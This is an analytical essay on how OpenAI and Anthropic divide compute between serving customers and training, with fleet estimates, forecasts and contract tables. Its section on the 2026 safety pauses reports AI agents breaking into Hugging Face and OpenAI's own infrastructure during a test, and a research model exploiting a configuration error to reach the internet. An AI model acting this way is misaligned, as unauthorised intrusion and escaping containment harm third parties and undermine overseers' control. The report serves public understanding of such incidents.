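| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
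|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, with no users served | 1,700,000 | 5.2 × 10^27 | 10 times |
| Half the fleet | 850,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5 times |
| A tenth of a year's development compute | 345,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2 times |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips | 250,000 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 times |
| Enough to match Grok 4 | 163,000 | 5 × 10^26 | equal |

In this calculation, serving halves the largest possible training run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of about five months. A developer could in principle make up for the missing chips by training for twice as long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but expects that runs could stop getting longer after 2027. A six-month run would also be unattractive to a company whose rivals release new models every few months.

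In practice, OpenAI could not have put 850,000 H100-equivalents into one run. That would take about 340,000 Blackwell chips, more than three times the number it used for Astra several months later. Its chips were also spread over many sites. Developers can train across several sites, but the chips then exchange results over slower links. The older chips that OpenAI already had at the end of 2024 made up as much as 22% of its computing power a year later, and mixing them with Blackwell chips would slow the whole run.

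The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would stop all its experiments for three months. If it instead gave the final run a tenth of a year's development compute, about the share in 2024, the run would total 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, still twice Grok 4's total. With the same tenth going to the final run, the share of its compute that OpenAI used for serving could have risen from half to about three-quarters and still left enough for a run as large as Grok 4's.

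Astra's cluster equalled only about 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the fleet it had when it trained the model. Far more chips served users or ran experiments elsewhere, so the number of linked chips at one site probably limited the run more than the total did. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. How soon that happens depends more on construction, power and deliveries from Nvidia than on how many customers OpenAI is serving at the time.

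The margin would not last if training runs returned to their old rate of growth. That trend would have reached five times Grok 4's compute in mid-2026, and a run of that size needs about 813,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. That is nearly all the chips OpenAI had for development at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet has been growing about fourfold a year, a little more slowly than the fivefold trend in training runs. At those rates, final runs would take up a growing share of the fleet, and the use of chips for serving would eventually limit the size of those runs directly.

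### Which development work gives way first

A developer that moves chips from development to serving customers is likely to cut experiments before the final training run. Suppose it has 100 units of development compute, uses 10 for the final run, and then moves 20 to serving. If it protects the final run, the rest of its development drops from 90 units to 70, a cut of 22%. Halving the final run instead would free only 5 units and would weaken its product.

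Running too few experiments can still make the final training run smaller. OpenAI could have paid for a GPT-5 as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, it had not yet learned how to apply the new methods at that scale. It might have learned sooner with more compute for experiments. This evidence suggests that serving users limited OpenAI's experiments in 2025, at least for a time, and limited its final runs only indirectly.

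OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to coding agents and notes that its available compute also grew significantly. This count does not measure the size of experiments, so researchers may have run more small ones because they could not get chips for large ones.

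OpenAI's researchers also use development compute when they run agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, or about $235 million over a working year for every thousand researchers. This was still a small share of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but it had grown since the start of the year, when the median researcher used agents only modestly.

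### The safety and security pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut back some of its training for security reasons unrelated to customer demand. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that training runs used to execute code. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that.

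The run restarted on August 28, although some smaller experimental runs were still waiting, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, OpenAI again paused tool-using training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1. These pauses make the 2026 record harder to interpret, since a run may have been missing or late for reasons unrelated to inference demand.

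If customer demand had been the main limit on training, or research the main limit on serving customers, OpenAI might have used the pauses to give users more chips. The best evidence of where the chips went comes from the week after August 7, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI's highest risk level. That week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI.

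These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Almost all of the freed compute therefore stayed in research. OpenAI also mentions reports of researchers finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra. Even if all the rest of the freed compute went to serving users, it would have added very little to the compute available for them.

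OpenAI reports that its compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply in the weeks after July 20, but it doesn't say where the chips this freed went. Chips that produce rollouts could easily have served customers instead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued, so both could have used the chips. The timing of OpenAI's usage limits is another clue to where they went.

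| Date in 2026 | Training at OpenAI | Limits on users |
|---|---|---|
| By July 13 | Normal | Five-hour limit lifted for paying users |
| July 20 | Code execution shut down, then restored with restrictions | Still lifted |
| August 7 | Further restrictions on Astra | Still lifted |
| August 25 | Largest reinforcement learning run still on hold | Five-hour limit restored for Plus users |
| August 28 | Largest run restarted | Restored |

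OpenAI lifted the 5-hour limit a week before it restricted training, so the training pause can't have been the reason. Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026) described the change as temporary from the start, connected it with competition from Anthropic, and mentioned efficiency gains that gave users of GPT-5.6 Sol 10% more usage. Goel's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus* (2026) reported the limit's return, which came three days before OpenAI restarted its largest run, as one would expect if chips had moved to users and then back. But the limit also returned shortly before the launch of Astra, and OpenAI may have wanted to keep serving chips free for the new model.

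No similar breakdown is available for the September pause. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the pause covered employees' use of the most advanced models as well as reinforcement learning. It therefore probably freed some chips that were already set up for inference. By late November, OpenAI's customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra and reaching their Codex limits sooner. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests. This change in metering is weak evidence about OpenAI's supply of chips.

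The new safeguards also use compute after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. If rollouts make up 90% of the compute in a reinforcement learning run and OpenAI monitors all of them, the run needs 18% more compute. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could then do about 15% less of this training, the same reduction as if 15% of the chips had gone to serving customers. Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

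Anthropic also held back some training that summer. It disclosed in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. There are no public figures for how many chips this freed. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the same quarter, so the pause can't have come close to relieving its shortage.

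## Forecasts of the split between serving and training

Serving accounted for at most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and about half of OpenAI's in 2025. Forecasters disagree about whether these shares will rise or fall. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, made calculations within a single year that supported each view.

### The case for a growing serving share

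Dylan Patel says that most people expect inference to take the larger part of AI compute, and Sam Altman said the same of OpenAI's new capacity in 2025. In *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview from earlier in 2026, Patel estimated how much compute Anthropic would need to support its growing sales. He assumed that the company would add $60 billion of annual revenue over the next ten months. At the profit margins last reported in the press, serving the extra customers would take about $40 billion of compute a year. Renting a gigawatt of capacity cost roughly $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need four more gigawatts even if its research fleet did not grow.

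An OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's whole fleet at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had added four gigawatts and used all of it to serve customers, serving would have taken at least 74% of the combined total.

Anthropic did gain the revenue Patel had expected. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $81 billion in October, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Understanding AI. But Anthropic spent only about 19 cents on serving compute per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, including free users, whereas Patel's figures imply 67 cents. At Anthropic's rate, $60 billion of new revenue takes about $11 billion of compute, or 1.1 gigawatts at Patel's price per gigawatt.

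A forecast that the serving share will rise must therefore assume that customers' use of compute will grow faster than the fleet, which fast-growing sales don't guarantee. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports growth of about tenfold a year in token demand and three- to fourfold in compute supply. At those rates, the serving share would rise only if the compute needed per token fell by less than about two-thirds a year.

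### The case for a growing research share

By August 2026, Patel expected the opposite, saying in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that AI developers would give "less and less compute" to inference over time. He put the current split at 40% for inference, 50% for research and 10% for the runs that produce released models.

Patel put revenue per megawatt of serving capacity at $30–40 million a year. If better models raised this to $60–70 million, a developer with 100 megawatts could cut the share used for serving from 40% to 30% and still increase its annual revenue from about $1.4 billion to nearly $2 billion. It could earn even more by keeping the share at 40%, but Patel thinks the executives and boards of OpenAI and Anthropic would rather use the chips for research. They expect much more capable AI to be worth far more than current sales.

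The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether shareholders would accept this. If a developer had 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and could earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt, it would give up $200 billion a year by moving another tenth of its fleet to training.

In the logarithmic model of allocation, serving's share is a/(a + b), where a stands for demand and b for the worth of better models. A 40% share means b is 1.5 times a, and a 30% share means b is 2.3 times a. If a doubles, roughly as Dylan Patel's revenue figures suggest, b has to more than triple for serving's share to fall from 40% to 30%. If b also doubles, the share stays at 40%.

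Automated research is the most likely reason for b to rise that fast. AI researchers could use many more chips than human researchers, who can plan and interpret only so many experiments. The older *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027 also projects that compute will shift towards research automation through 2027. It estimates that by the end of that year, a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed on only 6% of its compute, so most of the additional demand would presumably come from their experiments and the data they generate.

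Anthropic's amended prospectus supports the premise that AI is taking over research work. Shetti and Basil's *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* reports that the company's models are doing a growing share of its research and development, and that Anthropic is considering more human oversight of some research decisions. Neither statement commits the company to giving research a larger share of its chips.

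Dylan Patel thinks the shift had already begun by August. He argued that Anthropic was getting more chips each month while its monthly revenue gains had levelled off, so a larger share of the new capacity must have gone to research. The third-quarter accounts are inconclusive. If short-term capacity cost twice the usual price, Anthropic's fleet grew by only about a third while revenue grew by 47%. The company may also have served many more tokens for each extra dollar of revenue after its price cuts.

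Forecasters disagree partly because "inference" has two meanings. Patel expects most compute to go to forward passes for training, such as rollouts. If these count as inference, inference could take most of the world's AI compute even as the share used for serving falls.

Serving could also keep growing in absolute terms. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that inference will be a bigger market than oil. If a fleet grew from 2 to 16 gigawatts while serving's share fell from 40% to 30%, serving capacity would still grow sixfold.

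### Taking chips from other users

A developer can also expand serving and training together by outbidding other users for chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20%. Even with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. Smaller developers, companies running open models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements probably used much of the rest.

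These shares are tentative. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but only about 16 million were working if installation takes three months, and only 12 million if it takes six. Google and Meta don't disclose how much of their compute goes to frontier models. Epoch AI later gave a range of 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind.

Epoch AI illustrates how long the room for growth could last. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world's total triples, their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

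Patel expects them to get there sooner. He estimates that each had about 2 gigawatts or slightly less at the start of 2026 and would have more than 5 by the end. He also estimates that together they were taking about 30% of the capacity added that year. Contracts already signed would give them as much as 40–50% of the 50 gigawatts he expects the world to add in 2027. At their recent rate of growth, the two companies would together have about 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. That would take at least 90% of the 70 gigawatts he expects the world to add that year, and he doubts they can get that much.

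Price is one obstacle. Patel says almost anyone can make money serving an open model at the usual price of $10–15 million per megawatt. He thinks the two companies would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the supply. Each additional chip for research would then cost two to five times as much.

Once OpenAI and Anthropic have most of the world's chips, their fleets can grow only about as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that for the fleets to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending did grow that fast in the third quarter of 2026, when Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI. But all of them except Microsoft now spend more on investment than their operations bring in.

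SemiAnalysis considers the construction planned for 2027 largely secure, but is less sure about 2028 because of a freeze on permits in Texas. Voters could also slow construction elsewhere. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, in an election where many candidates opposed data centres.

### Anthropic's orders

Anthropic's contracts show where its future chips are supposed to come from. Tom's Hardware compiled the terms from the original prospectus.

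| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (Google TPUs) | about $161.2 billion in rent | five-year leases, some from 2026 | only if there is a default |
| Google (TPUs) | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion, estimated | deliveries 2028 to 2031 | not stated |
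| SpaceX (Nvidia GPUs) | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice after initial periods |
| Amazon (including Trainium) | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft (Nvidia GPUs) | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale (Nvidia GPUs) | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | in limited cases, such as late delivery |
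| Lambda (Nvidia GPUs) | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site |
| AMD (GPUs) | expected to exceed $20 billion | first capacity in 2027 | only after a serious breach by AMD |

These deals add up to roughly $800 billion, and the amended prospectus raised the total to $895.4 billion. About $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and nearly half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Payments would therefore average around $115 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, almost three times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

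Unless revenue grows very fast, serving customers would take much less than that and leave plenty of the ordered compute for development. Anthropic would still have to find the money to pay for it. At 19 cents of serving compute per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue for serving to use a third of $115 billion. At October's $81 billion, serving would use only 13%. If price cuts doubled the compute needed per dollar of revenue, serving would use a third at about $100 billion in revenue.

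The SpaceX lease is unusual because SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, written for investors, gives the terms first disclosed in May 2026, under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, up to $45 billion in all. By October, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion, and the monthly payment was due to reach about $3.1 billion at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December.

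Patel says SpaceX has sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt a year. At those prices, $3.1 billion a month buys about 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts, or 19% to 30% of a fleet of 5 gigawatts. SpaceX could charge this much because it had built its data centres without waiting for a customer. Most cloud companies need a signed contract before they can borrow to build, so they have less bargaining power. Patel thinks Meta could do what SpaceX did.

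Because of the lease, serving Anthropic's users may leave xAI with less compute for training. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents in full, held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, around half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The loss to Grok's largest training runs was probably small, because Colossus 1's mixture of chips made it a poor site for such runs and xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. However, xAI could have used the Colossus 1 chips for experiments and rollouts.

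The initial periods of the lease end in January and March 2027. After that, SpaceX can also cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX cancelled because it wanted the chips for Grok or had found a customer willing to pay more, Anthropic would have three months to replace up to 30% of a 5-gigawatt fleet. If it couldn't, it would have to reduce service to users or take chips from its own research.

### Whether developers can pay for the chips

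Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that nearly $50 billion of debt had financed data centres and chips for Anthropic, part of a programme Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying.

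The remaining $4.5 billion had no such protection. Investors charged 8.5% interest on it and 5.75% on the largest protected part. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the company that leases out the TPUs must also repay the protected lenders first. Five data-centre projects raised another $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, with conditional support from Google.

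Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on frontier compute in the near term. Broadcom and its partners, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, want to extend the TPU arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Lenders arranged much of the original financing before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, so they were willing to lend against growth that had not yet happened.

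Conditions then became less favourable. Shetti and Basil report that Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that some suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if that financing became unavailable. OpenAI raised $11 billion of the $30 billion it hoped for in its latest funding round, according to Understanding AI. The Information called capital rather than compute the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from three cloud companies. A shortage of capital would affect companies that borrow to build data centres early on.

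If financing becomes scarce, already funded contracts are likely to survive longer than new ones, so the shortage would affect training runs in 2028 and later more than those in 2027.

### How many agents could run at once

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once if they were based on frontier models, or billions if they were based on efficient open models. The estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, draws on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, tests of serving speed and the hourly cost of an agent's work. Memory limits the number of agents because each needs its own KV cache.

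The lower figure is slightly more than one agent for each of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, and the upper figure is nearly six. If developers used half of this memory for training, research and other work, between 16 million and 86 million agents could still run for customers.

The full 33 to 171 million agents would be a lot for programming, but ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so only about 3% to 14% of them could have an agent running at any moment. In July, 0.7% of OpenAI's individual users used Codex at all, and most of them presumably ran it for only part of the day. Demand from agents could therefore grow many times over before reaching this limit, unless each person began running dozens of them.

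The gap between frontier and open models also gives companies a way to preserve compute for training. A developer could move routine tasks to a small model and free most of the memory those tasks had used. This would be harder if customers insisted on the best model, as many did in 2026.

### If demand slows

In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that third-quarter revenue had grown 45%, to $16.8 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. The amended prospectus put growth at 47%, down from 132% and 144% in the previous two quarters.

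Revenue growth of 47% a quarter still amounts to 4.7-fold growth a year, which is faster than the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for Anthropic's compute spending. If serving costs remained the same fraction of revenue, serving's share of compute spending would therefore still rise slowly. The share would fall only if revenue growth dropped below about 41% a quarter.

Other signs are mixed. Understanding AI cites data from Ramp, a payments company, showing that the share of Ramp's business customers paying for Anthropic's services had barely grown since July. But Anthropic's existing customers spent about ten times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier. A person at the October investor meeting told Reuters that Anthropic expected annualised revenue of $110 billion by the end of the year. Annualised revenue would have to grow by about 17% a month to reach that from $81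 billion in October, slightly faster than in the third quarter.

Some of the reasons for Anthropic's slowdown would not reduce the industry's use of chips. Business Standard reports that Meta and Microsoft, both large Anthropic customers, were relying more on their own AI tools, and other customers may have switched to OpenAI. These companies still need inference but now run it on other developers' chips. Anthropic also cut back on sales of Claude's output for training other models (distillation), which had made up 5–7% of its revenue. That decision did free some of its serving capacity.

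Developers may also slow their sales by holding back their best models for safety or regulatory reasons. Patel expects this to reduce revenue per megawatt, because competitors would have time to catch up. Developers would then be less able to outbid other users for chips, even if their researchers could still use the unreleased models.

The effect of slower demand on training would depend on timing. At first, Anthropic would still have the chips it had ordered and could give researchers the ones customers did not need. If it cancelled the SpaceX lease to save money, it would have fewer spare chips for research. Later, lower revenue would mean smaller orders and less compute for both serving and training.

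Small forecasting errors matter because Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that slight changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes one to two years later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). Over 18 months, revenue growing 47% a quarter increases tenfold, while revenue growing 30% a quarter increases less than fivefold. If a company ordered chips for 47% quarterly growth but grew 30% a quarter, it would have far more chips left for research than planned, but only about half the expected revenue to pay for its chips.

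### What the forecasts imply for training runs

The table below compares the forecasts for a developer that starts with 100 units of compute, divided as Patel described: 40 for serving, 50 for research and 10 for the runs that produce released models. Its compute then grows for two years, either fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently did, or 2.25-fold a year, the rate at which AI 2027 expects the world's stock to grow. The last column shows how much of the developer's development compute the runs for released models would need if they continued to grow fivefold a year, from 10 units to 250.

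| Fleet growth per year | Serving share after two years | Total fleet | Development compute | Share needed for released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 60% | 1,600 | 640 | 39% |
| Fourfold | 30% | 1,600 | 1,120 | 22% |
| 2.25-fold | 60% | 506 | 203 | more than all of it |
| 2.25-fold | 30% | 506 | 354 | 71% |

Runs for released models took 17% of development compute at the start. That share rises in every row because the runs grow faster than the fleet. With fourfold growth, the developer can keep to the trend even if serving takes 60%, though it has to give up some experiments. It cannot keep to the trend at that serving share if growth is only 2.25-fold.

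Fleet growth matters more than the serving share in these examples. A developer with a fast-growing fleet that uses 60% of its compute for serving has more left for development than one with a slow-growing fleet that uses 30%. If OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer outbid other users for chips, training runs could therefore fall behind their old trend even if Patel's prediction about the split is right.

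The runs planned for 2027 have more room. Patel says that pre-training Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had several gigawatts. Reinforcement learning used even less power at any one time, at least at a single site. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 0.86 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio and 40% utilisation, 200 megawatts for 60 days would produce about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 70% of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. More efficient chips would raise this figure.

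If Anthropic has 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and serving takes 60%, it will have 2 gigawatts left for development, ten times what it used to pre-train Mythos. But it would struggle to link 2 gigawatts of chips for a single run, and Patel adds that more rollouts don't always improve a model.
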